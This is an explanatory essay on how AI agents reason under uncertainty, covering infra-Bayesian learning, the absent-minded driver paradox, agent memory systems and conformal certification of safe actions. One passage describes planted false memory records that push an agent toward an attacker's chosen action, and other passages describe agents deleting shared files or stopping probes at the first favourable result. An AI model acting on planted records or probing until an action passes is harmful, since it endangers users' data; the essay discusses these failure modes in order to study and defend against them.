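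*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (Gelb, 2025) gives an example with a richer set of theories. An agent assumes that a coin has some fixed bias and considers all biases equally likely. But the coin lands heads once, then tails twice, then heads four times, tails eight times, and so on. After 31 flips the agent has seen 21 heads and gives the next flip a 2/3 probability of heads, just as a run of 32 tails begins. It takes 11 tails to bring the prediction back to one half. In the next run it takes 21 heads, and the number grows with each run.

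Gelb argues that an agent in the physical world never has the true theory among those it considers. The world contains the agent's own hardware and other systems at least as complex, and no agent can run a model more complex than itself. A reader objected in the comments below the essay that an agent can sometimes identify a theory without being able to run it. For example, suppose one function gives the size of the largest group of points in a network that are all connected to each other, and another gives the size of the largest group with no connections between them. Both are infeasible to compute for large networks, but a single query about a fully connected network tells them apart. Someone replied that such examples are contrived, and that no set of theories can be practical to write down, feasible to learn and still contain an exact description of the universe.

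Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed infra-Bayesianism to relax this requirement. In it, a hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, which can describe one part of the world and leave the rest open. Appel, writing as Diffractor in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020), gives the example "every other bit is a 0". The set contains every distribution over bit sequences with that property, so an agent can learn the pattern even if the remaining bits come from a process it could never model. In the folder example, a hypothesis might be that the holding area always returns files on request, with no claim about who uses the folder or when. The agent judges each policy by its worst expected value over the set, as in maxmin expected utility.

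Gelb illustrates the decision rule with Omega, who is very good at predicting people. Omega picks one of two yes-or-no questions and offers a bet on the answer, which pays $1.10 if the agent is right and costs $1 if it is wrong. Each answer is equally likely to be yes or no, so a Bayesian agent expects to gain 5 cents and accepts. But if the questions are independent, both of its planned answers are correct only a quarter of the time. The rest of the time, Omega can pick a question that the agent will get wrong, so the agent loses about 48 cents on average (0.25 × $1.10 − 0.75 × $1).

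An infra-Bayesian agent can fix the probabilities of the answers and leave open how Omega chooses the question. For any answers the agent plans to give, its set of distributions then includes one in which Omega picks the damaging question. In the worst case, betting loses, so the agent declines. A Bayesian could try adding a theory about Omega's malice, but Omega adapts to the agent's planned answers. Gelb argues that the Bayesian must either accept the loss or believe, oddly, that its own answer influences the correct one.

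### Updating a set of distributions

Worst-case reasoning can make an agent abandon a good plan halfway through. Appel shows this with an example in which an agent sees the result of a fair coin flip and then says "heads" or "tails". The agent is in one of two environments and has no probabilities for which one is real. In Copy, it earns 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise. In Reverse Heads, it earns 0.5 after tails, whatever it says, and after heads it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads".

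| Plan | Copy | Reverse Heads | Worse of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always say "tails" | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Name the side that came up | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Before the toss, the better plan is to say "tails" however the coin lands. If the coin then lands heads and the agent considers only what can still happen, either word earns 1 in one environment and 0 in the other, so the agent no longer has a reason to say "tails".

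The infra-Bayesian update restores it by recording what the plan would have earned if the coin had landed tails. That branch contributes 0.5 to the original value in Copy and 0.25 in Reverse Heads. With these amounts included, the worst case is 0.5 for saying "tails" and 0.25 for saying "heads", as before the toss. In the full theory, each distribution in a hypothesis therefore comes with an extra number for the value of branches that the evidence has ruled out. If every hypothesis contains one distribution, the update reduces to Bayes' rule.

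### What infra-Bayesian agents can learn

*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) proves a first learning guarantee for bandits of this kind, and *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) extends it to a much larger class of problems. Each hypothesis there assigns a set of distributions to every action. A hypothesis is true if the environment's behavior always follows some distribution in the set for the action taken, even one chosen adversarially or in response to the agent's past actions. Several hypotheses can be true at once. A household robot's hypothesis could use ordinary probabilities for how objects move and a set of distributions for what people do.

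Regret in this setting is the reward that a true hypothesis guarantees minus the agent's total reward. If the best action under that hypothesis is worth at least 0.4 per step, regret after T steps is 0.4T minus the total reward. Appel and Kosoy prove that regret grows roughly in proportion to the square root of T in two important classes of problem. With 100 times as many steps, total regret is about 10 times as large, so regret per step falls to about a tenth. For one of these classes, learning in repeated episodes with a limited number of states, the best earlier bound grew as T to the power 2/3.

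The learning method works like a prediction market. Each hypothesis has a bettor who bets against the market's forecasts when they conflict with that hypothesis, and a separate pessimistic bettor profits when the forecasts overestimate reward. The market sets its forecasts so that the bettors' total wealth never changes. This limits how much any bettor can win, so the forecasts can't stay wrong for long in a way that the bettor for a true hypothesis could profit from. The method is too slow for practical use, and Appel and Kosoy leave open whether a fast one exists for the episodic problems.

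The agent still needs at least one true hypothesis, though a true partial hypothesis is easier to find than a complete theory. A hypothesis that allows anything to happen is always true, but an agent relying on it can guarantee nothing better than the worst possible outcome. A hypothesis that rules out something real can mislead the agent as badly as a false theory would. For example, the hypothesis that Railway's backups survive the deletion of a volume would not have saved the data, even if it left everything else open.

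In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) present what they call the first working infra-Bayesian learning agent. It handles only small problems in which the state never changes. In one test, the agent chooses between two arms. The first pays off with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and an unknown process picks new values at every step. The agent always pulls the second arm, which guarantees an average payoff of at least 0.4. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior over those ranges would do the same.

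Their trap test shows a larger difference. One arm gives a reward 70% of the time and the other 30%, and the agent has to learn which is better. In a risky world, the agent also has a small chance of losing 1,000 each time it picks the better arm. The infra-Bayesian agent assigns probabilities to which arm is better, but not to whether the world is risky. The table compares it with Bayesian agents that always choose the action with the highest expected reward.

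| Worlds that are risky | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4.0% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% | 4.0% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 65.0% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0.0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

In mostly safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret is about 100 times the Bayesian's. Pulling the worse arm in a safe world loses 0.4 on average, so the infra-Bayesian agent's regret of 39.6 corresponds to 99 such pulls, which means it almost never used the better arm. Its regret grows in proportion to the number of steps, unlike the regret in Appel and Kosoy's theorems.

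The 65% catastrophe rate comes from a Bayesian agent with a prior of 1% that the world was risky, when 99% of worlds were. In risky worlds, the expected loss from one pull of the trapped arm appears to be 9.6, since most of the regrets that Aryal and colleagues report for those worlds are whole multiples of 9.6. That would put the chance of a catastrophe at about 1% per pull. A Bayesian agent that knew which arm gave the higher reward would then avoid the trapped arm whenever it put the chance of a risky world above about 4%, so even a rough prior of 10% would have kept it away.

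## When the agent is unsure of its own memory and position

Belief supports, posterior weights and infra-Bayesian updates all depend on the agent's complete history of actions and observations, which few working agents have. A language model can read only a limited amount of text at a time, so in a long task the software around it deletes older messages or replaces them with a summary. The agent may then be unsure what it has learned, what users have told it, or which steps it has already taken.

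### What an agent still knows after forgetting

The logic of knowledge offers a definition that covers this case. Ronald Fagin, Joseph Halpern, Yoram Moses and Moshe Vardi set it out in their book *Reasoning About Knowledge* (1995). A point is one possible course of events together with a moment in it. Let mem(x) be all the information the agent has at point x, including notes and messages it can still read. If mem(x) = mem(y), the agent can't tell x from y. It knows a statement if the statement is true at every point it can't tell from the present one. For an action a, this gives

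the agent knows at x that a is safe ⇔ a ∈ Γ(y) for every y with mem(y) = mem(x)

This is the certification rule with points as the readings. The points that the agent can't distinguish from its present one always include the present one. So if the agent knows that an action is safe, meaning safe at all of those points, the action is safe. This guarantee holds for an ideal agent that overlooks no possible point.

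If an agent loses information and nothing else changes, the set of plausible readings can grow but not shrink. Points the agent couldn't tell apart before still look the same, so every open reading stays open, and readings it had ruled out may return. In the folder example, a perfect ownership check that finds no sharing rules out R2, so deletion passes. If a summary then omits the result of the check, R2 returns and deletion is no longer certified as safe, even though the folder hasn't changed.

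Game theorists call this imperfect recall. In *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) define an agent's experience as the sequence of what it could distinguish and what it did. An agent has perfect recall if any two situations it can't tell apart follow the same experience. Imperfect recall can also occur without memory loss. They mention an organization whose members act at different times and follow simple instructions because communication is difficult. This resembles several copies of a language model taking turns on one task.

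Sometimes the agent can keep a conclusion without the evidence for it. Piccione and Rubinstein's reply to their critics, *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), describes an officer who can't tell the artillery where the enemy is but can tell it whether to fire. An agent could likewise store "deletion passed at 14:05 after an ownership check" and discard the details. The note is useful only until someone changes the folder.

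Absentmindedness is a more extreme failure of recall, in which an agent can't tell an earlier moment from a later one in the same course of events. Suppose an agent's session restarts during a refund, and it can't tell whether it has already paid. Paying is correct if it hasn't but would be a costly error if it has, so the certification rule blocks the refund until the agent looks up the status of the charge.

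### The absent-minded driver

In Piccione and Rubinstein's best-known example, the agent can't look anything up. A driver leaves a bar and will reach one or two junctions. The exit at the first leads to a disastrous area, worth 0, and the exit at the second leads home, worth 4. If he continues past both, he spends the night at a motel, worth 1. The junctions look the same, and he can't remember whether he has already passed one.

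A driver who always exits gets 0, and one who always continues gets 1. Tossing a coin at each junction raises the average to 1.25. If he continues with probability p, his expected payoff is

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²

This is highest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3.

At a junction, he thinks again. If he made this trip many times with p = 2/3, he would reach the second junction two-thirds as often as the first, so 1 / (1 + 2/3) = 3/5 of the junctions he met would be first ones. Piccione and Rubinstein treat this long-run share as his belief. From the first junction, a given p is worth 4p − 3p², and from the second it is worth 4 − 3p. The naive calculation averages the two:

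3/5 · (4p − 3p²) + 2/5 · (4 − 3p) = 1.6 + 1.2p − 1.8p²

The best p is now 1/3, which appears to be worth 1.8, compared with 1.6 for the original plan. But a driver who used 1/3 on every trip would average only 1, no more than if he never took an exit. He knew at the bar that he would reach a junction, and his preferences haven't changed, yet the calculation leads him to a worse plan.

Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, deny that there is a paradox. They argue that the driver controls only what he does at the junction where he is, and that he knows he would reason the same way at the other one. He should therefore treat his behavior at the other junction as fixed and check whether he has a reason to behave differently here. If he continues with probability 2/3 there, his options here are worth

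- exit: 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 1.6
- continue: 3/5 × (2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 4) + 2/5 × 1 = 1.6

Continuing and exiting have the same expected payoff if he continues with probability 2/3 at the other junction, so he has no reason to abandon 2/3. With any lower probability there, continuing would be better here, and with any higher one, exiting would be better, so no other probability is stable. The naive calculation changes p at both junctions but keeps the belief of 3/5, which is correct only for a driver who uses 2/3.

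Letting the belief change along with p does not solve the problem. Piccione and Rubinstein report an approach, described by Barton Lipman, in which the driver assumes that any new p will also apply at later junctions. Under this assumption, the only plan the driver would not revise at a junction is to exit with probability 5/9. A commenter on Wei Dai's essay *The Absent-Minded Driver* maximized the average payoff over all junctions visited and got a p of about 0.53. This average counts a trip twice if it reaches both junctions, although the driver receives only one payoff per trip.

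| How the driver chooses p | Probability of continuing | Average payoff per trip |
|---|---|---|
| Plans ahead at the bar | 2/3 | 1.33 |
| Naive calculation with belief 3/5 | 1/3 | 1.00 |
| Naive calculation with matching belief | 4/9 | 1.19 |
| Highest average over junctions visited | 0.53 | 1.28 |
| Treats the other junction as fixed | 2/3 | 1.33 |

Aumann and colleagues' test has limits too. As Wei Dai notes, if the driver can't randomize, no choice in this example passes it. If he would continue at the other junction, he is equally likely to be at either, and exiting is worth 2 while continuing is worth 1. If he would exit at the other junction, he must be at the first, and continuing is worth 4. In some problems, several choices pass, but not all of them are the best plan. Wei Dai proposes instead that the driver remember or recompute the plan that was best at the start and carry it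 out.

Piccione and Rubinstein accept that their critics' assumptions lead back to 2/3, but they don't accept that those are the only reasonable assumptions. They ask why the driver should treat a change at this junction as a one-off when he would face identical circumstances at the next. The question applies especially well to software, because a program with the same input and settings generally behaves the same way each time. Recomputing the original plan avoids the difficulty because the plan covers both junctions. *Remarks on the absentminded driver* (2003) also concludes that the driver only appears to be in danger of abandoning his plan.

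The driver's belief about his position can also change without any new information. In *The Forgetful Passenger* (Aumann, Hart and Perry, 1997), a car exits with probability 1/2 at each of two junctions. At the start, the probability that it will leave at the first junction is 1/2. Over many trips, 2/3 of the junctions the car reaches are first junctions, so a passenger who can't identify the current junction assigns probability 2/3 to its being the first. The probability that the car leaves at the first junction then falls to 1/3, because it is now measured per junction reached instead of per trip. A designer faces the same difference when choosing whether to limit harm per run or per decision.

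### The worst case over the two junctions

None of the replies that Piccione and Rubinstein survey uses a worst-case rule, but it is easy to work one out. The driver gives no probability to either junction and judges each p by the junction where it is worth less. The difference in value between the second junction and the first is

(4 − 3p) − (4p − 3p²) = (1 − p)(4 − 3p)

This is never negative for a probability p, so the first junction is the worse one unless p = 1, when the two are equal. A plan has the same value at the first junction as at the bar, so the worst-case rule also gives p = 2/3, with a guaranteed expected payoff of 4/3.

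The agreement depends on the payoffs. Suppose home is at the first exit and the disastrous area at the second. The best plan is always to exit, which gets the driver home for a payoff of 4. But at the second junction, exiting would be worth 0 and continuing 1, so a plan that continues with probability p is worth p there. At the first junction the same plan is worth 4(1 − p) + p², which is never less than p. An agent that judges each plan by its value at the worse junction therefore always continues and gets 1 instead of 4.

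The agent is protecting itself at a junction that the best plan never reaches. Each plan needs its own list of possible positions. A driver who always exits never reaches the second junction, so it comes off that plan's list, and the rule chooses the best plan again. This correction may not be enough in problems where chance also affects the agent's position. Harsanyi's objection then applies again, because a position can determine the choice however rarely the agent is in it.

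### Stale, conflicting, incomplete and planted records

Piccione and Rubinstein give their absent-minded driver no external memory aid. Agents do have notes and logs, and much of their doubt about memory is therefore doubt about whether those records are correct. Akewar and Ranjan distinguish stale, conflicting, incomplete and corrupted memory, and each affects the set of plausible readings differently.

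A record may have been true when it was made but not now, so the agent also has to consider readings in which the fact has since changed. These readings become more probable as the record ages. If 1% of recipient addresses change each month, an address last checked a year ago has about an 11% chance of being wrong.

When records conflict, the agent should consider every reading they support until it has a reason to prefer one. A later date or a more authoritative source may be such a reason. The agent should also consider that all the records may be wrong. For example, if it has two old addresses for the operations team, both may be out of date.

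With incomplete records, the agent may not notice that anything is missing. Suppose a user says at the start of a long task that nothing in a certain folder may be deleted without approval, and a later summary omits this. The same summary could have come from a conversation without the instruction, so both readings belong in the set. How much weight the missing instruction deserves depends on how reliable the summaries are. If 30% of users give such an instruction and summaries drop it one time in five, an agent that finds no instruction should still put the probability that there was one at

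0.30 × 0.20 / (0.30 × 0.20 + 0.70) ≈ 0.08

An agent that treats the summary of its earlier work as complete assigns zero probability to the summary having omitted a prohibition. If the summary did omit one, the agent becomes less cautious, when the gap in its memory should have made it more cautious.

Someone who plants a false record wants the agent to act on it, so the record usually supports the action that person wants, whereas ordinary errors are as likely to discourage an action as to encourage it. Signs of reliability count for less because the person may have imitated them, and several records that agree may all come from the same person. The agent therefore has to keep considering the reading in which the record is false, and a useful probe is one whose result that person could not have influenced. In Akewar and Ranjan's simulator, an agent that trusted the best reading acted unsafely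 in 62.5% of episodes with poisoned memory, compared with 24.1% with stale records, though the simulator's designers chose how deceptive each kind of evidence would be.

### A memory with several conclusions

Many memory systems store one conclusion for each question, which can make an error last. *Belief Memory* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that gets repeated timeouts from an online service and records that the service has failed. It then avoids the service, so it never finds out that the cause was a temporary limit on requests.

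Their system, BeliefMem, stores each conclusion that an observation has supported, along with a confidence score. A language model extracts the conclusions from the agent's observations and estimates how strongly each observation supports them. A new conclusion starts with a score between 0.7 and 0.9. When a further observation with strength Δ supports it, a noisy-OR rule raises the score p to

p′ = min(1 − (1 − p)(1 − Δ), 0.99)

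The rule treats each observation as a separate chance of establishing the conclusion. If "the folder is temporary" has a score of 0.7, an observation of strength 0.5 raises it to 1 − 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85, and another raises it to 0.925. Repetition can inflate the score if the system counts each reading of the same note as new evidence. Three readings of an outdated note, each with a strength of 0.7, would raise a score from 0 to about 0.97.

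If an observation supports a rival conclusion, BeliefMem lowers the old conclusion's score to 0.25 and keeps the earlier score as history. Taken literally, this means that an observation supporting only one conclusion always puts that conclusion first, even after many observations that supported another. BeliefMem can therefore switch conclusions as abruptly as a memory that stores only one. The advantage is that the losing conclusion stays in memory, where the agent can still see and test it.

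When the agent needs a memory, BeliefMem ranks entries by relevance and recency and returns up to four conclusions for each question. Age lowers an entry's rank but not its score, so an old entry that is retrieved looks as well supported as it did when last updated. This is misleading if the entry is out of date.

Liao and colleagues tested BeliefMem on LoCoMo, a set of questions about long conversations, and ALFWorld, a text game in which an agent does household tasks. On LoCoMo, with GPT-4o-mini, BeliefMem averaged an F1 score (a measure of word overlap with the correct answers) of 42.4. The best competitor, Mem0, scored 35.2 when Liao and colleagues ran it and 41.0 according to its developers. On ALFWorld, BeliefMem completed 59.9% of tasks using half of the past experience and 58.7% using all of it. The best competitor, ReadAgent, completed 54.0%, and an agent without memory completed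 22.4%.

They also removed parts of the system.

| What the agent gets from memory | ALFWorld success (%) | LoCoMo F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Only the most likely conclusion | 28.7 | 22.6 |
| All conclusions, without scores | 51.8 | 28.5 |
| All conclusions with scores | 59.9 | 42.4 |

In the household tasks, most of the gain comes from the agent simply seeing the alternatives. In the conversations, the scores contribute more, probably because the agent has to choose between conflicting statements. However, the top row is a weak example of a memory that stores one conclusion per question. Mem0 is also this kind of memory and does much better on both tests, so a designer switching from a good one would gain less than the table shows.

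Liao and colleagues also ran a test closer to the problem of corrupted records. They started with 102 flawed entries that ranked so high that the agent never saw the correct conclusion, then supplied a series of ten observations, some correct and some misleading. BeliefMem moved the correct conclusion above the flawed one after an average of 4.75 updates, and did so nearly twice as often as a memory with one conclusion per question. In a separate test on 211 conversation questions, the true conclusion ended up with the highest score in 87.7% of cases, so an agent that trusted the top conclusion would have been wrong about one time in eight.

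### A belief that the agent can query

BeliefMem derives its conclusions from past observations. *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (Kumar, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a world model that also tracks possibilities the agent has not observed. A world model here is a component, separate from the language model, that tracks the environment and predicts the effects of actions. Most world models let an agent query what would happen if it took a certain action. This one also lets the agent query what is known and unknown about the present.

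A driver who is about to change lanes may be unable to see into the blind spot. If the driver decides by simulating several possible futures, there might be no other car in any of them, and the driver would go ahead. If the driver can ask directly whether the blind spot is clear, the answer is unknown, so the obvious next step is to look. Simulated futures also mix uncertainty about what is there now with uncertainty about what will happen next.

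In the household game, the model keeps a probability for every place an object might be. The agent can query the model for an egg's location and get a ranked list of places. When the agent finds a place empty, the model rules it out and rescales the remaining probabilities. For simulation, Kumar and colleagues use WALL-E, an existing method that checks whether a proposed action is valid but doesn't predict its full result.

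The experiments tested three language models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-14B and Sonnet 4.6) on household tasks in ALFWorld, a game of elementary science experiments and a grid navigation game. In every combination of model and environment, the agent with access to both beliefs and simulation earned more reward or needed fewer steps than the basic agent. Sonnet could already do most of the household and science tasks and gained only a little efficiency there. It gained much more in the grid game, where its basic performance left room for improvement.

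Good record-keeping could explain these gains, so Kumar and colleagues built a version with memory alone. It stored everything the agent had seen, but when the agent queried an unseen object, it returned only that the object had not been observed yet. With the two smaller models, memory alone helped in some settings, but the full belief consistently did better.

The belief also contained knowledge from the game's rules about where objects can start, so the comparison doesn't isolate the value of representing uncertainty. In one task, Sonnet had to heat an egg that was already in the garbage can and then put it back there. With only its memory, the agent searched the fridge, shelves, cabinets and drawers, including places where the game never puts eggs, until it ran out of steps. With the belief, it had a list of permitted places, and it looked in the garbage can after a few unsuccessful searches.

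Kumar and colleagues also tested what an agent gains from knowing the probabilities of the possible places, beyond the list of places itself (the belief support from the earlier discussion of shields). They changed the household game so that some starting places were much more likely than others, with the second most likely place about 42% as likely as the first. One agent received the possible places with their probabilities, and another received the same places in random order without them. Both had similar success, but the agent with probabilities took fewer steps. In this experiment, the probabilities mainly helped the agent decide where to look first.

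Kumar and colleagues wrote the beliefs and their updates by hand for each game, so the results show how much an accurate belief helps an agent, but not how to obtain one. A coding agent has no rulebook listing every place a colleague might keep results.

### What the agent does with its beliefs

In both studies, the language model receives the beliefs and then chooses an action without a set rule. That works well in a household game, where searching the wrong drawer wastes only one step. Deleting the wrong folder can do more harm, and a better memory doesn't determine how much doubt is acceptable before deleting one.

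Suppose BeliefMem returns "temporary" with a score of 0.9 and "shared" with a score of 0.25. An agent that trusts the highest-scoring reading deletes the files. Under the certification rule, the agent can't delete them if 0.25 is high enough to keep "shared" in the plausible set, but the system has no standard for deciding whether it is. Expected utility requires probabilities that add up to 1. Rescaling the scores would give 0.78 and 0.22, but Liao and colleagues state that the scores are not calibrated probabilities, so the result would have no clear meaning. A designer could calibrate a threshold on past cases, as SafeCommit does, and use BeliefMem only to supply the candidate readings.

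## Whether the true reading is in the set

A calibrated threshold can only keep or reject readings that a person or program has already proposed. If the folder is shared and R2 is not on the list, an agent that follows the certification rule will delete the files, just as an agent that trusts the best reading would. The omission matters more for the certification rule because its advantage comes from checking less likely readings, which an agent that trusts the best reading would ignore anyway.

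An agent that maximizes expected utility can reserve some probability for possibilities nobody has listed. Suppose the ownership check has ruled out R2, but the agent reserves 1% for unlisted readings in which deletion would lose 1,000 units. Deletion is then worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 1000 = −0.1, so the agent moves the files instead. The 1% is a guess, but it still helps. The certification rule can't use such a reserve. If "something unforeseen" counts as a reading in which deletion is unsafe, no probe can rule it out and deletion never passes. The same entry would block almost every other action, so designers have to leave it out and rely on their list.

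### Readings that nobody proposed

Let r* be the true reading and β the probability of a proposal miss, which means that r* was never a candidate. The plausible set W can lack r* because the proposal step left it out, or because the threshold excluded it afterwards. If calibration keeps r* with probability at least 1 − α whenever it is a candidate, then

P(r* ∉ W) ≤ β + (1 − β)α ≤ α + β

If the safety map is correct, a certified action can be unsafe only when r* is outside W, so the probability of an unsafe action is also at most α + β.

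Akewar and Ranjan tested this in their simulator by removing the true reading from the candidates in a random share of episodes. They kept α at 0.05 and left the calibration unchanged. The results are in percent.

| Proposal misses | Unsafe actions | Bound α + β |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 2.6 | 5.0 |
| 2.0 | 3.9 | 7.0 |
| 5.0 | 6.2 | 10.0 |
| 10.1 | 10.1 | 15.1 |

When the true reading was missing from the list, the agent took an unsafe action roughly three-quarters of the time. The agent never fell back, even when one list in ten lacked the true reading, so every episode without an unsafe action ended in success. The simulator's probes test one candidate at a time. If the true reading is missing, the answer is always no, and each "no" removes a candidate that might have blocked a wrong action. A designer could treat a run of negative answers as a sign that the list is incomplete.

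Calibration can't add a missing reading, because the threshold only determines which candidates stay in the set. It can compensate for cases where the true reading isn't among the candidates if those cases are rarer than α and developers count them as failures in the calibration data. If the true reading were missing in 2% of cases, the threshold would have to keep it in about 96.9% of the remaining cases to reach 95% overall. If it were missing in 6% of cases, no threshold could reach 95%.

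The simulator removed readings at random, but people and language models are more likely to overlook unusual situations. Those may be the situations in which a routine action does harm. The bound still holds on average, but β could be close to zero for ordinary folders and very high for folders that have just changed use.

The experiment doesn't show how large β would be for a real agent. Akewar and Ranjan recommend that audits measure which unsafe signatures the list omits, as well as whether its descriptions match a reference answer. An audit of 300 cases that finds no misses shows with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below about 1%. But auditors can count only the misses they recognize, and an auditor who didn't know about symbolic links would mark many incomplete lists as complete. Agents that reason over theories have the same problem when they give the true theory a prior of zero.

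### Safety among the actions taken

Even with a complete list, 95% coverage doesn't mean that 95% of an agent's actions are safe. SafeCommit's run without probes kept to its 5% limit even though about 5.3% of the actions were unsafe, because the limit applies to all episodes. For the actions alone the theorem implies only

P(unsafe | the agent acts) ≤ α / P(the agent acts)

The agent acted in 47.2% of episodes, so with α at 0.05, up to 10.6% of its actions could have been unsafe. If it had acted in 10% of episodes, the limit would have been 50%.

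An action passes most easily when the plausible set is small, so the cases in which an agent acts are not a random sample. A set may be small because the evidence is good or because the true reading has been left out. Angelopoulos and colleagues warn that coverage among cases selected for follow-up can be far below the average. Jin and Ren (2024), in *Confidence on the Focal*, cite an example from drug discovery, where researchers look for compounds whose prediction set contains only "active". More than 30% of those sets were wrong, although the method had a nominal miss rate of 1%.

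Jin and Ren's method restores coverage among selected cases by changing the calibration sample. Suppose deletion passes a first screening for some folder. The method keeps only the calibration cases that would have passed the same screening in that folder's place and calculates a new threshold from them. This works for any selection rule that ignores the order of the calibration cases, but it needs more data. If 47.2% of cases pass the screening, about 940 of 2,000 calibration cases remain, or about 19 of 40. Nineteen is the smallest number that can support a 5% level.

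The agent then has to check deletion against the new set, and deletion may fail that check. The guarantee's 5% limit is a share of all screened cases, including those in which the agent doesn't act. If 80% of them pass the second check, up to 5% / 0.8 = 6.25% of the resulting actions could be unsafe.

### Coverage after a probe

SafeCommit's theorem requires coverage to hold when the agent stops probing, but a noisy probe can remove the true reading before then. For example, the ownership check misses one shared folder in twenty, so an agent that drops R2 whenever the check finds no sharing will wrongly drop it for 5% of shared folders. Because only 7% of folders are shared, this adds 0.35 percentage points to the average risk, but a team that shares its folder faces the full 5%.

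Repeating the check can make an agent more likely to drop R2 wrongly. If the agent runs the check up to three times, the errors are independent, and it drops R2 after the first clean result, it will wrongly drop R2 for about 14% of shared folders. An agent that probes until an action passes is prone to this error because it stops at the first favorable result.

Truthful probes can also remove the true reading from the plausible set. SafeCommit's algorithm rebuilds the set after each probe, and the new evidence changes the scores. If the threshold comes from cases that developers scored before any probing, the true reading may now score above it and be excluded.

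One solution is to calibrate at the stopping point. Developers run the whole procedure on every calibration case and record the true answer's score when it stops. Each case contributes one score, however many steps it took, so there is no penalty for the repeated looks. *Active Spiking Perception* (2026), a paper on recognizing three-dimensional objects in stages, proves that this method keeps the ordinary guarantee. The stopping rule can't depend on the threshold that developers are trying to set. SafeCommit's rule does depend on it, because the agent stops when an action passes. Its developers would first have to fix a provisional stopping threshold on separate data.

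### Risk over many actions

An agent on a long task may act dozens of times. If it takes 20 certified actions with a 5% risk of a coverage failure each, and the failures are independent, the probability of at least one is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

If each action's set of readings has a 95% chance of containing the true one, the probability that at least one set in a task misses it can range from 5%, if the failures always occur together, to 100%, if they never coincide and the task is long enough. Some of these failures do no harm, because the action may happen to be safe anyway, but 95% coverage per action still guarantees very little about the whole task.

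A simple remedy is to divide a total risk budget among the actions. A budget of 5% allows 0.25% for each of 20 actions, and the total risk stays within 5% whether or not the failures are independent. This requires more calibration data, since a level of 0.25% needs at least 399 cases and 5% needs only 19. When the number of actions isn't known in advance, the agent could assign half of the remaining budget to each new action. The tenth action would then get about 0.005%, which takes more than 20,000 cases to calibrate.

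Akewar and Ranjan also suggest time-uniform conformal methods, whose guarantees hold at every moment at once. *Time-uniform conformal and PAC prediction* (Scharfstein and Kuchibhotla, 2026) develops one for calibration data that arrives case by case. Developers often check results as they come in and stop when the plausible sets seem precise enough. Stopping this way can make the usual threshold too strict, because that threshold is valid only for a sample size fixed in advance. The time-uniform version uses a more cautious threshold after each case, which keeps expected coverage at the required level whenever the developers stop.

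The two researchers compared the methods on 100 simulated streams of 100,000 cases, with a coverage target of 90%. The lowest coverage at any point in a stream averaged 83.8% with the ordinary method and 89.0% with theirs.

This helps developers who keep updating a threshold, but it doesn't solve the problem of the 20 actions. "Time" here counts calibration cases, which must be independent draws from one source. The guarantee covers one new case at whatever point calibration stops, so if every action has a 5% risk, the risks still add up. A method in *E-Values Expand the Scope of Conformal Prediction* (2025) comes closer to what a long task needs. For data that arrives in batches, it provides sets that are valid across all the batches at once.

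Another option is to watch for accumulating risk while the agent runs. Opoku and Banahene's alarm keeps a running score that rises when a step carries more risk than the target allows. The agent stops or escalates if the score reaches 20 times its starting value. Under acceptable operation the score does not rise on average, so by Ville's inequality it has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching that threshold. This limits false alarms but not the harm that can happen before the alarm goes off.

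### When past cases are no longer a guide

All these guarantees need calibration cases that resemble the new ones. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) show that a small change can break this resemblance. They kept the questions and the trained model the same and changed only two settings for running the model, quantization and temperature. Quantization stores the model's numbers at lower precision to save memory, and temperature controls how evenly the model spreads its probability over the possible answers.

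Suppose a model gives the true answer a probability of 0.20 and a wrong one 0.80. If the nonconformity score is one minus the probability, the true answer scores 0.80 and is in the set when the threshold is 0.85. Halving the temperature squares the odds, so the true answer's probability falls to about 0.06. Its score rises to 0.94, so it drops out of the set, although neither the question nor the model has changed.

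The experiments covered eight small models, four benchmarks and twelve combinations of settings, with a target coverage of 90%. On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, average coverage was 90.2% when calibration and use had the same settings. When the settings differed, it fell to 63.9% on average and to 50.8% with the worst choice of calibration settings. Mixing calibration cases from all twelve combinations gave only 68.6% on MMLU-Pro. On some other benchmarks coverage fell much less, and in some cases it rose.

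Doula and Mühlhäuser restore coverage by calibrating each combination separately and using the largest of the twelve thresholds. This worst-case rule protects only the settings that developers thought to calibrate, and it makes the sets larger. For a tool-using agent, the equivalent would be to recalibrate for every new version of a tool.

Reweighting is less cautious. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) gives more weight to calibration prompts that resemble the new one, and it achieved better coverage than the standard method when the subject matter changed. But if a file tool starts following symbolic links after an update, the prompts look the same, so weights based on them won't reflect the change.

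Opoku and Banahene apply similar weights to entire runs. Under drift, their guaranteed risk limit grows from α to α + L·D, where D measures the distance between the weighted old runs and the current ones, and L measures how quickly risk can change with that distance. They acknowledge that no method can certify the original limit after a shift without an assumption linking the old cases to the new.

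Both quantities have to be estimated, and the estimates can make the limit useless. In a stress test with a target risk of 0.08, the margin for drift and limited data had a median of 0.675, while the observed risk after the shift was 0.003. The method controlled risk mainly by intervening in most runs. The margin was a reasonable warning that the calibration data no longer applied, but it was far too loose as a limit on risk.

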